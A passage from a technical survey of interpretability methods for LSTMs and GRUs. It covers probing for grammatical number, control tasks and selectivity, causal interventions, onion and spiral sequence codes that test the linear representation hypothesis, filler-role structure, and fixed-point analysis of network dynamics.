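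Before building the probes, they had looked at the 15 units one by one. Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them was connected only very weakly to the output. They could not tell from the activations alone whether the network was computing this switch or whether the activations merely correlated with it.

### Reading the subject's number

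In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied the same method to the English agreement network of Gulordava and colleagues. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and saved $h$, $c$ and the three gates of both layers at every word. They labelled each vector by whether the main verb was singular or plural, and trained a separate probe for each of the ten components. Then they sorted new sentences by whether the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over all words, where guessing would score 0.50.

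| Component | First layer, network right | First layer, network wrong | Second layer, network right | Second layer, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $h$ | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state $c$ | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The drop to 0.65 is more informative than the 0.91 alone. Any probe can score well at "boys", where the current word is itself plural, but this one did far worse on similar sentences when the network was going to choose the wrong verb. The information it reads therefore has some connection with the network's choice of verb. Some of the test sets were small, though, with as few as 50 sentences.

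### A code that changes along the sentence

A probe trained on all words at once can work well only if the network encodes number in much the same way throughout the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues used a technique from neuroscience to test whether it does. They took sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6, trained a separate probe for each word position, and then applied each probe at every position.

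A toy layer with two units shows what such a test can reveal. Let $s$ be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and suppose $h$ is $(s, 0)$ at the subject and $(0, s)$ at every later word. A probe trained at the subject reads only the first unit, so it is perfect there and useless at later words, although the state still encodes the subject's number. A probe trained at any later word works at all the later words.

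When the network got a sentence right, its second layer's cell state behaved much like this toy. Probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly to other positions, but probes trained in between worked about equally well at one another's positions, with a slight dip at the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network has a short-lived "surface" code at and around the subject and a more stable "deep" code for the words that follow. This fits what Lakretz and colleagues found, that many units follow the latest noun while a few keep the subject's number.

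On sentences that the network got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the first two positions, before any attractor appeared, and it fell below 50% after the attractor. With only two possible answers, a score below chance suggests that the probe was reading the opposite number, probably the attractor's. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the low score to mean that the state no longer contains the information.

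That seems to conflict with the observation by Lakretz and colleagues that units 776 and 988 nearly always favoured the correct form, even when the network as a whole did not. This may be partly because Lakretz and colleagues built their sentences from templates, while sentences from Wikipedia give the network more opportunities to mistake the subject. The two units may also have encoded the correct grammatical number while many others had switched to the attractor's. The probe adds up contributions from all 650 units, so its result could have reflected those others.

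### Nudging the state

Since the trouble seemed to begin at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there. They stopped the network just after it had read the subject and applied four probes, for $h$ and $c$ in each layer. Then they moved each vector slightly in the direction that would bring its probe's answer closer to the correct label. For a logistic probe $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, with label $y = 1$ for plural and $y = 0$ for singular, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to $h$ is $(p - y)\,w$. Moving against this gradient gives

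$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where the step size $\eta$ was 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives $p = 0.3$, each unit moves by 0.35 times its weight in the probe. If $p$ is already 0.99, hardly anything moves. The network then reads the rest of the sentence from the altered state without further help.

The intervention raised the network's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 original test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, a gain of 3 correct sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the 369 nonsense versions, a gain of 18. The figures without intervention are slightly lower than those Gulordava and colleagues published, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not find the reason.

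The gain shows that the probe found a direction with causal influence, because moving the state at the subject along that direction changed which verb form the network preferred several words later. A direction that reflected only an irrelevant quirk of the training data should not have this effect. The altered network is not a better model of English, since Giulianelli and colleagues supplied the correct number each time.

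The probes also stayed more accurate for the rest of the sentence after the nudge, even on the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly. Before the nudge, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" as the next word after "An official estimate issued in 2003". After the nudge, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, while the probabilities of the words in between barely changed.

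Giulianelli and colleagues do not report two further runs that would have strengthened their case. A nudge towards the wrong number should lower accuracy, and a nudge of the same size in a random direction should have no effect. The researchers also changed both vectors in both layers together, so their result does not show which of the four changes mattered.

### Does the probe learn the task itself?

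Most probing studies do not intervene on the network and rely on accuracy alone. This is risky because a powerful probe with enough labelled examples can learn almost any task from states that merely preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this problem. They probed for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "past-tense verb", in ELMo, a language model whose two LSTM layers read text in both directions.

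For comparison, they created a *control task*. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. Nothing about English helps to predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results are for ELMo's first layer.

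| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it could learn meaningless tags nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo itself sorts words into parts of speech. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

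The large probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe separately picked up that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name, then combined the two clues itself.

Control tasks have met with objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the usual classifier with prompts. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, so it had the worst selectivity of the probes compared. Another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that the state cannot help with random tags. This explanation seems right, because a random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the state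 usually contains. Accuracy on the control task therefore partly measures how easy it is to read the current word from the state.

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because it could identify the words more easily there, not because that layer represents parts of speech better.

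### What an untrained LSTM can do

Another check is to apply the same kind of probe to an untrained LSTM, whose weights are still at their random starting values. Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs this way in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed for parts of speech and for "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied how many labelled sentences the probe learned from, out of about 50,000.

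The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the first layer of the language model trained on 63 million sentences, the first layer of an untrained LSTM, and a baseline that gives each word its most common label.

| Labels and share of sentences used | Trained | Untrained | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 96.7 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 96.0 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
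| Parts of speech, 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only about 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. Random weights still mix each new word with traces of earlier ones, and different words leave different traces, so the probe can learn which combinations go with which labels. With the untrained LSTM, all the lasting knowledge of English grammar is in the probe's weights, and the LSTM contributes only a record of recent words.

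Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to identify neighbouring words from the hidden state. Probes on the untrained LSTMs were more accurate than probes on any trained one. Training apparently discards some detail about the exact words and makes grammar easier to extract, so a probe can learn parts of speech from about 500 sentences. High accuracy with few labelled examples is therefore better evidence about the network than high accuracy with many.

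Hewitt and Liang similarly compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's learned word vectors. Training the LSTM layers made little difference to a linear probe's accuracy, which was 96.3% on the untrained LSTM and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but it raised selectivity from 20.6 to 31.4.

### Information that the task does not need

Even a selective probe may find something that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created such a case with bidirectional LSTMs trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one set of training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the decision. They then probed the networks for tense, using other sentences in both past and present.

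The probe was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a network trained on the same amount of data in mixed tenses. Chance was 50%. Accuracy was similar for the subject's number, at 78.9% for a network that had seen only singular subjects and 81.5% for the comparison network.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text and already distinguish past from present. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% for both networks. This is still above chance, so the states contained some information about tense that the task did not require.

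They also built a task in which one feature was certain to be irrelevant. The network was given two strings of the letters a, b and c, and had to determine whether both began with the same letter. The letter c never came first, and in one version it appeared at random in half the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c well above chance. Shrinking the network lowered the probe's accuracy but left the network's accuracy on the task about the same, which suggests that larger networks carry irrelevant information because they have spare capacity.

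Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, since a network cannot use information that its state lacks. But Barez and colleagues point out that low accuracy may also mean that the probe is too simple to extract what is there, as with some non-linear codes. Similarly, a probe trained at the wrong word finds nothing in the toy code that moves from one unit to the other.

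### Right information behind a wrong answer

Probes can also find information that the network seems to have but fails to use. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) studied Basque, where noun endings show both number and case (the noun's role in the sentence) and the verb agrees with up to three nouns. They removed the noun endings and trained an LSTM with 150 units, reading in both directions, to restore them. This is difficult partly because the ending *-ak* has two uses. *Pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu* normally means "the person sees the trees", but it can also mean "it is the tree that sees the people".

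Probes read the noun's number with 95.0% accuracy when the network chose the right ending and 74.7% when it chose the wrong one. For case, the accuracies were 93.5% and 69.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the state largely contains the information needed for the right answer even when the network gets it wrong.

The figures support this only weakly. On the nouns with correct endings, always guessing the most common label would score 67.3% for number and 61.7% for case. The paper gives no such baseline for the errors, so it is unclear how much better than guessing the probes did on them. A wrong ending can also be wrong in only one property. If the network writes *-ek* where the plural *-ak* belongs, the case is wrong but the number is right, so a probe for number should succeed. The probes also had two hidden layers and no control task.

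A second experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the state at a noun, whether the noun belonged with the nearest verb. In sentences with *da* ("is"), the probe was right 70.2% of the time when the network had chosen the right ending, but only 56.2% when it had chosen the wrong one. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.4% overall. Here the network's failures seem to come from missing information, or at least from information that a linear probe cannot read.

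### From readable to used

Neuroscientists face the same gap. Hu and colleagues mention that researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person categorises the object. Their remedy is to intervene, and Giulianelli and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on an LSTM.

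Even when a network uses a property, a probe for it may rely partly on features that have no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined this with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Some features with a large weight in the probe also influenced the model's behaviour, and ablating these flipped the output much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A probe's weights therefore don't reliably show which parts of the state the network uses.

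Accuracy also doesn't show how prominent a property is. If one unit out of 650 is always 0.01 for plural and −0.01 for singular, a probe can be perfect even though grammatical number accounts for almost none of the variation in the state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) therefore reverses the procedure and tries to reconstruct the activations from properties such as grammatical category and word identity, to compare how much each contributes. This also addresses a weakness of ordinary probes, which may recognise individual words and infer the category from them.

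For some purposes, however, it is enough that a probe can read the information. If someone can recover a speaker's identity from a speech model's activations, that is a privacy problem whether or not the model uses that information.

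## Are concepts always directions in the hidden state?

A linear probe looks for one direction in the space of hidden states, so it works well only if the network stores the concept as a direction. The weak form of the *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks encode some concepts this way, and the strong form is that they encode all concepts this way.

The weak form is fairly well supported for LSTMs. Unit 988, which stores a singular subject, is a direction along a single axis, and when Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the state slightly along their probes' directions, the network's choice of verb changed. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) claim to have found one in GRUs in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*.

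### Why directions are convenient

Let $u$ and $v$ be directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, with $u$ standing for "plural" and $v$ for "past tense", and let

$$h = a\,u + b\,v$$

The network can store number and tense in the same units by adding their two vectors. The dot product $u \cdot h = a$ gives the number, unaffected by the tense. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ changes the tense without changing the number. An LSTM's gates take weighted sums of $h$, so every gate can read such a direction in one step.

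A layer of 650 units can have at most 650 directions that are all at right angles to each other. If $u \cdot v$ is 0.1 instead of 0, the dot product is $a + 0.1b$ instead of $a$, and a network with more concepts than units will have some of this interference.

In this picture, the direction identifies the concept, and the distance along it gives the concept's intensity. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses "linear" in this sense. A common way to steer a model relies on this picture. Researchers average the model's activations over true statements, subtract the average over false ones, and add the difference to later activations. According to the essay, such steering may have no effect or make the output incoherent where the geometry is not linear.

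An LSTM can also represent a count as a direction. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs and GRUs to read 1 to 20 tokens followed by a trigger, then produce the same number of response tokens. A single counter that goes up before the trigger and down after it would solve this task. In an LSTM with 20 units, they found a direction that behaved like this counter. When they replaced the state's value along this direction with the value from another run, the LSTM produced the predicted number of responses in 82.6% of trials. Swapping the raw values of two units that visibly tracked the count worked in only 39.9% of trials.

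However, a successful edit does not show which variables a network uses. In GRUs trained on a variant of the task with one token for both phases, flexible linear edits worked over 95% of the time for the single counter, and equally well for a different program with two counters, one for tokens read and one for tokens produced. The single counter is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can produce either version.

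### Swapping part of one run into another

These edits are *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching that copies part of the state from one run (the source) into another (the base). If that part holds one particular variable, the network should continue as if only that variable had changed.

Csordás and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how a GRU remembers a list. They trained GRUs on a million random sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After a marker, the network had to repeat the sequence, and it received each token it produced as its next input. By the bottleneck argument, the state at the marker must contain the whole sequence.

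A natural guess is that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations. Suppose the base input is "x d y c" and the source input is "b q a r". If the guess is right, replacing the base's values in the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with the source's should make the network produce "b d a c", which neither run had as its input.

The subspaces need not line up with single units, so Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation $R$ of the state to find them:

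$$h' = R^{\top}\big(m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - m) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the rotated coordinates that belong to the chosen positions and 0 for the others. Training adjusted $R$ and the assignment of coordinates to positions, while the GRU's weights stayed fixed.

They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and an edit based on magnitude, which the next example explains. The table gives the share of correct sequences, averaged over five networks of each size.

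| Units | Task itself | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks keep each position in its own subspace. The two smallest repeat sequences almost as well, but neither kind of subspace explains how. (The paper's introduction counts the 128-unit network among those with a subspace for each position, but the measured success there is 1%.)

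The columns are not quite comparable, because the test of single positions swapped about half of the positions at once, while the magnitude-based edit changed one token at a time. This difference cannot explain the gap between 0.00 and 0.87. If single changes work 87% of the time and fail independently, three changes at once should still all work about 66% of the time.

### Three tokens at three magnitudes

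Take a state with two units and four symbols, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). To store a sequence of three tokens with vectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, let

$$h = e_1 + 0.1\,e_2 + 0.01\,e_3$$

For the sequence B, A, D, this gives $h$ = (0, 1) + (0.1, 0) + (0, −0.01) = (0.10, 0.99). The network can recover the tokens in order by picking the symbol with the largest dot product, subtracting it at the right scale, and repeating.

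| Step | What is left of $h$ | Closest symbol | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.99) | B | 1 × B |
| 2 | (0.10, −0.01) | A | 0.1 × A |
| 3 | (0, −0.01) | D | 0.01 × D |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each step peels off a layer. A symbol is represented by the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and the magnitude along that direction encodes the symbol's position. In the standard linear picture, magnitude would instead encode the intensity of a concept.

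No single direction reads the second token alone. For any direction $w$,

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot e_1 + 0.1\,(w \cdot e_2) + 0.01\,(w \cdot e_3)$$

To remove the influence of the first token, $w$ would have to be at right angles to A, B, C and D, since any of them might come first. These vectors span the whole plane, so only $w = 0$ qualifies, and that also removes the second token's influence. An interchange intervention fails for the same reason, because no part of the plane holds only the token at position 2.

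It is still easy to change the second token for someone who knows the code. To replace A with C, add 0.1 × (C − A) = (−0.2, 0). The state becomes (−0.10, 0.99), and the same procedure now gives B, C, D. The magnitude-based edit in the experiment works this way:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

where $j$ is the position, and training finds the symbol vectors $e$ and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. Each unit has its own scaling parameters. As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, and accuracy fell to 21%.

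Each token only has to outweigh all later ones together, so the scales can shrink by any constant ratio below 0.5, not just by a factor of ten. A small hand-designed model with a ratio of 0.4 learned the task perfectly in all five training runs. At that ratio, the ninth token has a scale of $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007, so numerical precision eventually limits the length of the list. The trained GRUs handled nine tokens even with 16-bit numbers.

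### How closing gates set the magnitudes

In the 64-unit GRUs, the update gates of all units closed gradually and together as the network read the sequence. An update gate of 0.09 mixes 9% of the new candidate with 91% of the old state. Suppose for simplicity that the candidate depends only on the current token, and that the update gate takes the values 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. In the final state, the three tokens then have these weights:

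- first token: 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.991 = 0.81
- second token: 0.09 × 0.991 = 0.089
- third token: 0.009

The ratios are close to 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, as in the example.

In the 1,024-unit GRUs, by contrast, the gates closed sharply, and at different positions in different units. A unit whose gate closes after the third token keeps the value it had then. Different units therefore store different positions, which puts the positions in separate subspaces.

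An LSTM could build the magnitude code even more directly. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate takes the values 1, 0.1 and 0.01, then $c = g_1 + 0.1\,g_2 + 0.01\,g_3$, where $g_t$ is the candidate at step $t$. With the input gate at 1 and the forget gate at 0.1, the last token gets the largest magnitude instead, which suits repeating the list backwards. These equations show only that an LSTM can use such a code. Csordás and colleagues suspected that LSTMs would learn it too, but they tested only GRUs, because a GRU has just one vector to edit.

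### Room and feedback

If each symbol had its own direction at each position, the network would have to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions. The magnitude code needs only 30, so it suits a layer of 64 units better.

Besides lack of room, feedback helps explain the magnitude code, because the network has to receive the first token as input before it can subtract that token and expose the second. Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that received a blank at each step of the repetition instead of their own last output. With 64 units, these networks repeated sequences perfectly, and editing the subspaces for pairs of tokens worked in 95% of cases, compared with 41% for the magnitude-based edit. So 64 units are enough for a mostly linear solution, and networks of that size used the magnitude code only when they received the feedback needed to decode it.

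Ordinary probes missed almost all of this information. On the 64-unit networks with feedback, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%. A probe designed to repeatedly find the strongest token and subtract it recovered 97%. Someone who had tried only the first two probes might have concluded that the state contained little of the sequence.

The larger networks did use separate subspaces, so a defender of the linear view can argue that networks may use the magnitude code only when they are short of space. The task also suits the code unusually well. Its tokens are random and the network needs them in a fixed order, whereas processing a sentence may require knowing whether the subject is singular or plural at one moment and recalling a quotation mark from 50 words earlier at the next. Csordás and colleagues accept that an onion representation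 does not allow access to items in arbitrary order.

In response to the point about size, they argue that large language models also have far more features than units and may face the same pressure. This is a reasonable warning, but their experiment gives no evidence that such models use magnitude codes. The figures of 0.94 and 0.95 for the largest GRUs do not provide it either, because the edit can also succeed on a network that stores positions in separate subspaces. Those GRUs also close their gates in order, and each unit in the edit has its own rate of decay, so the edit can imitate sharp closing closely enough to work.

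The strong form of the hypothesis therefore does not hold for every trained network, though it could still be a good approximation for networks with plenty of capacity.

### The same question in an LSTM

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion hypothesis on an LSTM trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. One LSTM layer of 128 units reads a word as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds), and a second layer reproduces it. The researchers joined $h$ and $c$ into one vector $z$ of 256 numbers and measured what each phoneme adds to it, $\Delta z_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$.

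The size of $\Delta z_i$ was largest for the first phoneme and decreased for later ones, as the onion hypothesis predicts. But its direction also changed with position, so the same phoneme produced similar directions at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as its position advances. They rotate each pair of coordinates by an angle proportional to the position.

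They then edited $z$ to change one phoneme, for example to turn "ant" into "ast", and checked whether the second layer produced exactly the intended sequence. Some edits turned a real word into a made-up one, and others did the reverse.

| Edit | Made-up word as target | Real word as target |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace for each position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| One subspace for every two positions | 0.173 | 0.227 |
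| Magnitude (onion) | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Magnitude and rotation (spiral) | 0.723 | 0.927 |

Separate subspaces again fail where magnitude mostly works. The rotation helps mainly at later positions, where the magnitudes are too similar to tell the positions apart well. Extra flexibility does not explain its advantage, because the spiral edit has fewer trainable parameters than the onion edit.

Success also depended on whether the new sequence sounded like English. When Momeni and colleagues excluded made-up words containing three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words, the spiral edit's accuracy rose from 0.722 to 0.866. An edit can therefore fail because the network is bad at producing the resulting sequence, even if the edit uses the right code.

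Rotation reduces the contrast with the linear view. If each position rotated a phoneme's vector into a new set of perpendicular directions, each position would have its own subspace. The LSTM seems to go part of the way. One would also expect this network to have a tightly packed code, since its makers chose the smallest design that could repeat all the training words. Momeni and colleagues tested only this one trained network, so it is not known whether larger LSTMs rotate the vectors further and end up with separate subspaces, as the larger GRUs did.

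### Fillers and roles

A state that adds up one vector for each token cannot distinguish the list "2 1 7" from "2 7 1". To tell them apart, it has to connect each token with its position. *Filler-role* structure is a general way to do this, in which the token is the filler and its position is the role. In a sentence, the fillers could be words and the roles could be "subject", "verb" and "object".

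Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the version known as a tensor product representation. Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. The product $f r^{\top}$ is a table of each number in $f$ times each number in $r$, and the tables for all the pairs are added together. With fillers A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and roles first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1), the sequence B, A becomes

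$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this table by the vector for "second" gives (1, 0), which is A. This recovery is called unbinding, and it works only if no role vector is a combination of the others.

Momeni and colleagues point out that the onion code is a compressed case of this scheme. Its role vector holds the scaling factors for one position and multiplies the filler unit by unit, which keeps only the diagonal of the table. In the example with three magnitudes, the roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each is a multiple of the others, so unbinding is impossible and the network has to peel.

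Zhang and McCoy tested for filler-role structure in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. For each network, they trained a separate encoder to imitate its final state from filler-role pairs alone. For the LSTMs, the encoder imitated both $h$ and $c$. When the imitation replaced the real state, the LSTM trained to copy got every sequence right, and the one trained to reverse got 99.98% right.

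Linear probes did less well on the same LSTMs. The table shows how often they identified the token at each input position, in percent.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| Reverse | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

In both tasks, the easiest token to read is the one the network has to produce first. A magnitude code would have this effect, since the first token out has to be the strongest, but Zhang and McCoy did not test for one. Part of the difficulty in reading tokens may also come from how they trained the probes. For the first position in the reversing LSTM, the trained probe reached 65.9%, while a linear probe they derived from the imitation encoder reached 75.6%.

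The near-perfect substitution shows mainly that the state is close to a sum of vectors, one for each pair of token and position. It does not show that the vectors for "2 in first place" and "2 in fourth place" share anything, because 64 numbers for each filler and each role, with freely trained output weights, let the encoder give every pair a vector of its own. Zhang and McCoy found better evidence for a shared structure in an exploratory experiment, where the encoder still handled pairs they had left out of its training.

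An onion representation is also a sum of one vector for each token and position. Csordás and colleagues place it outside the linear hypothesis because no position has a subspace of its own. Zhang and McCoy call such codes "multi-dimensionally linear" and include them in their scheme. Both teams agree about the form of the state, but they differ over whether "linear" requires only that the parts add up or also that a fixed linear map can read each part separately. The small GRUs meet only the first requirement, and monitoring a network with linear probes depends on the second.

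### Features need not form a basis

Even if every concept is a direction, the state need not be a sum of all the network's concepts, each multiplied by its value. Suppose an LSTM has a direction (1, 0) for "young" and a direction (0, 1) for "male", and its state after "boy" is (1, 1). Some gates read "young" and others read "male". Another gate has weights along (1, 1) and a bias that lets it open only when both are present, so it responds specifically to "boy".

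All three concepts are directions, and the gates can read each one with a dot product. But (1, 0) + (0, 1) already gives the whole state, (1, 1). If we also add (1, 1) for "boy", we get (2, 2), which is twice the actual state. So no set of components that adds up to the state can include all three concepts at the values the gates read.

When 50 attributes and 1,000 nouns share the same 50 dimensions, the choice of components can make a simple gate look complicated. A gate that responds to one noun appears to depend on up to 50 attributes if a researcher describes the state by attributes, and a gate that responds to one attribute appears to depend on up to 1,000 nouns if the researcher describes it by nouns.

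"Boy" is then only a name for attributes that occur together, rather than a separate feature, since this network could not represent a boy without also representing youth. But the network still has weights that respond only to this combination, and a description in terms of attributes alone makes it hard to see what those weights do. This is a problem for methods such as sparse autoencoders, which use a single list of features for every activation vector.

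One approach is to start from the weights and find which directions the later computation reads. In an LSTM layer, each row of the four matrices $U$ is the direction in $h$ that one gate or candidate reads, and different rows can divide the same state differently.

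## Can the knowledge be described as motion through the space of states?

A direction in the state describes a single moment, and what happens next depends on the weights. The values of $h$ and $c$ at one step do not show which differences between states will last, which will fade, or where the next word will move the state. Some researchers therefore describe what a recurrent network has learned as the way its state moves, using tools from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a fixed rule.

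The bracket counter from the first section is a simple case. On letters, $c$ keeps whatever value it has, and if the output gate is open, $h = \tanh(c)$. Every state of the form $(c, \tanh(c))$ is then a *fixed point*, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. If something disturbs $h$ alone, the next step recomputes it from $c$ and the disturbance is gone. If something disturbs $c$, the change stays. The fixed points form a curve, and nearby states move onto it but not along it. This is a *line attractor*. (It has nothing to do with the "attractor" nouns of the agreement tests.)

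### Finding where the state stands still

In a trained network with hundreds of units, nobody can find such a curve by looking at the gates. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search. For a network that updates its whole state $s$ by $R(s, x)$, the quantity to minimise is

$$q(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert R(s, 0) - s \rVert^2$$

which measures how far one update with zero input moves the state. The researcher freezes the weights, starts from states that the network visits in normal running, and adjusts the state until $q$ is as small as possible. If $q$ reaches zero, the result is a fixed point. If it is merely tiny, the result is a *slow point*, which is often just as useful, because a network that reads 100 words does not need a memory that lasts forever.

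The next step is to find out what happens near such a point $s^*$. For a small disturbance $\delta$, the update is approximately linear:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t$$

where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) contains the derivative of every number in the new state with respect to every number in the old one. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of $J$, the update only multiplies the disturbance by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After ten steps, an eigenvalue of 0.5 leaves $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ of the disturbance, and an eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. Above 1, the disturbance grows. In the bracket unit that fades, the eigenvalue along $c$ is simply the value of the forget gate.

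A point is stable if disturbances shrink in every direction. At a *saddle*, they shrink in some directions and grow in others. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks change continuously instead of in steps, so their slow directions have eigenvalues near 0 instead of 1, but the reasoning is the same.)

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to hold three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must show the sign of the latest pulse until another arrives. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles, each with a single unstable direction, lying between the memories. The remaining two had no obvious use. When Sussillo and Barak gradually increased a pulse from zero to full size, the state passed closer to a saddle and then moved to the next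 memory.

A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, each of which could take any value. It stored the two values as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Only two points on the sheet were fixed. Elsewhere the state drifted, but too slowly to matter in a trial of about 30 seconds. Adding random noise to the network's weights made the drift faster and the output less accurate, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place.

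### A line for sentiment

These networks were not LSTMs, and their tasks were artificial. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and a simpler gated design. The networks learned to classify text as positive or negative from 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews or 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Unlike the network with the sentiment unit, they learned from labels.

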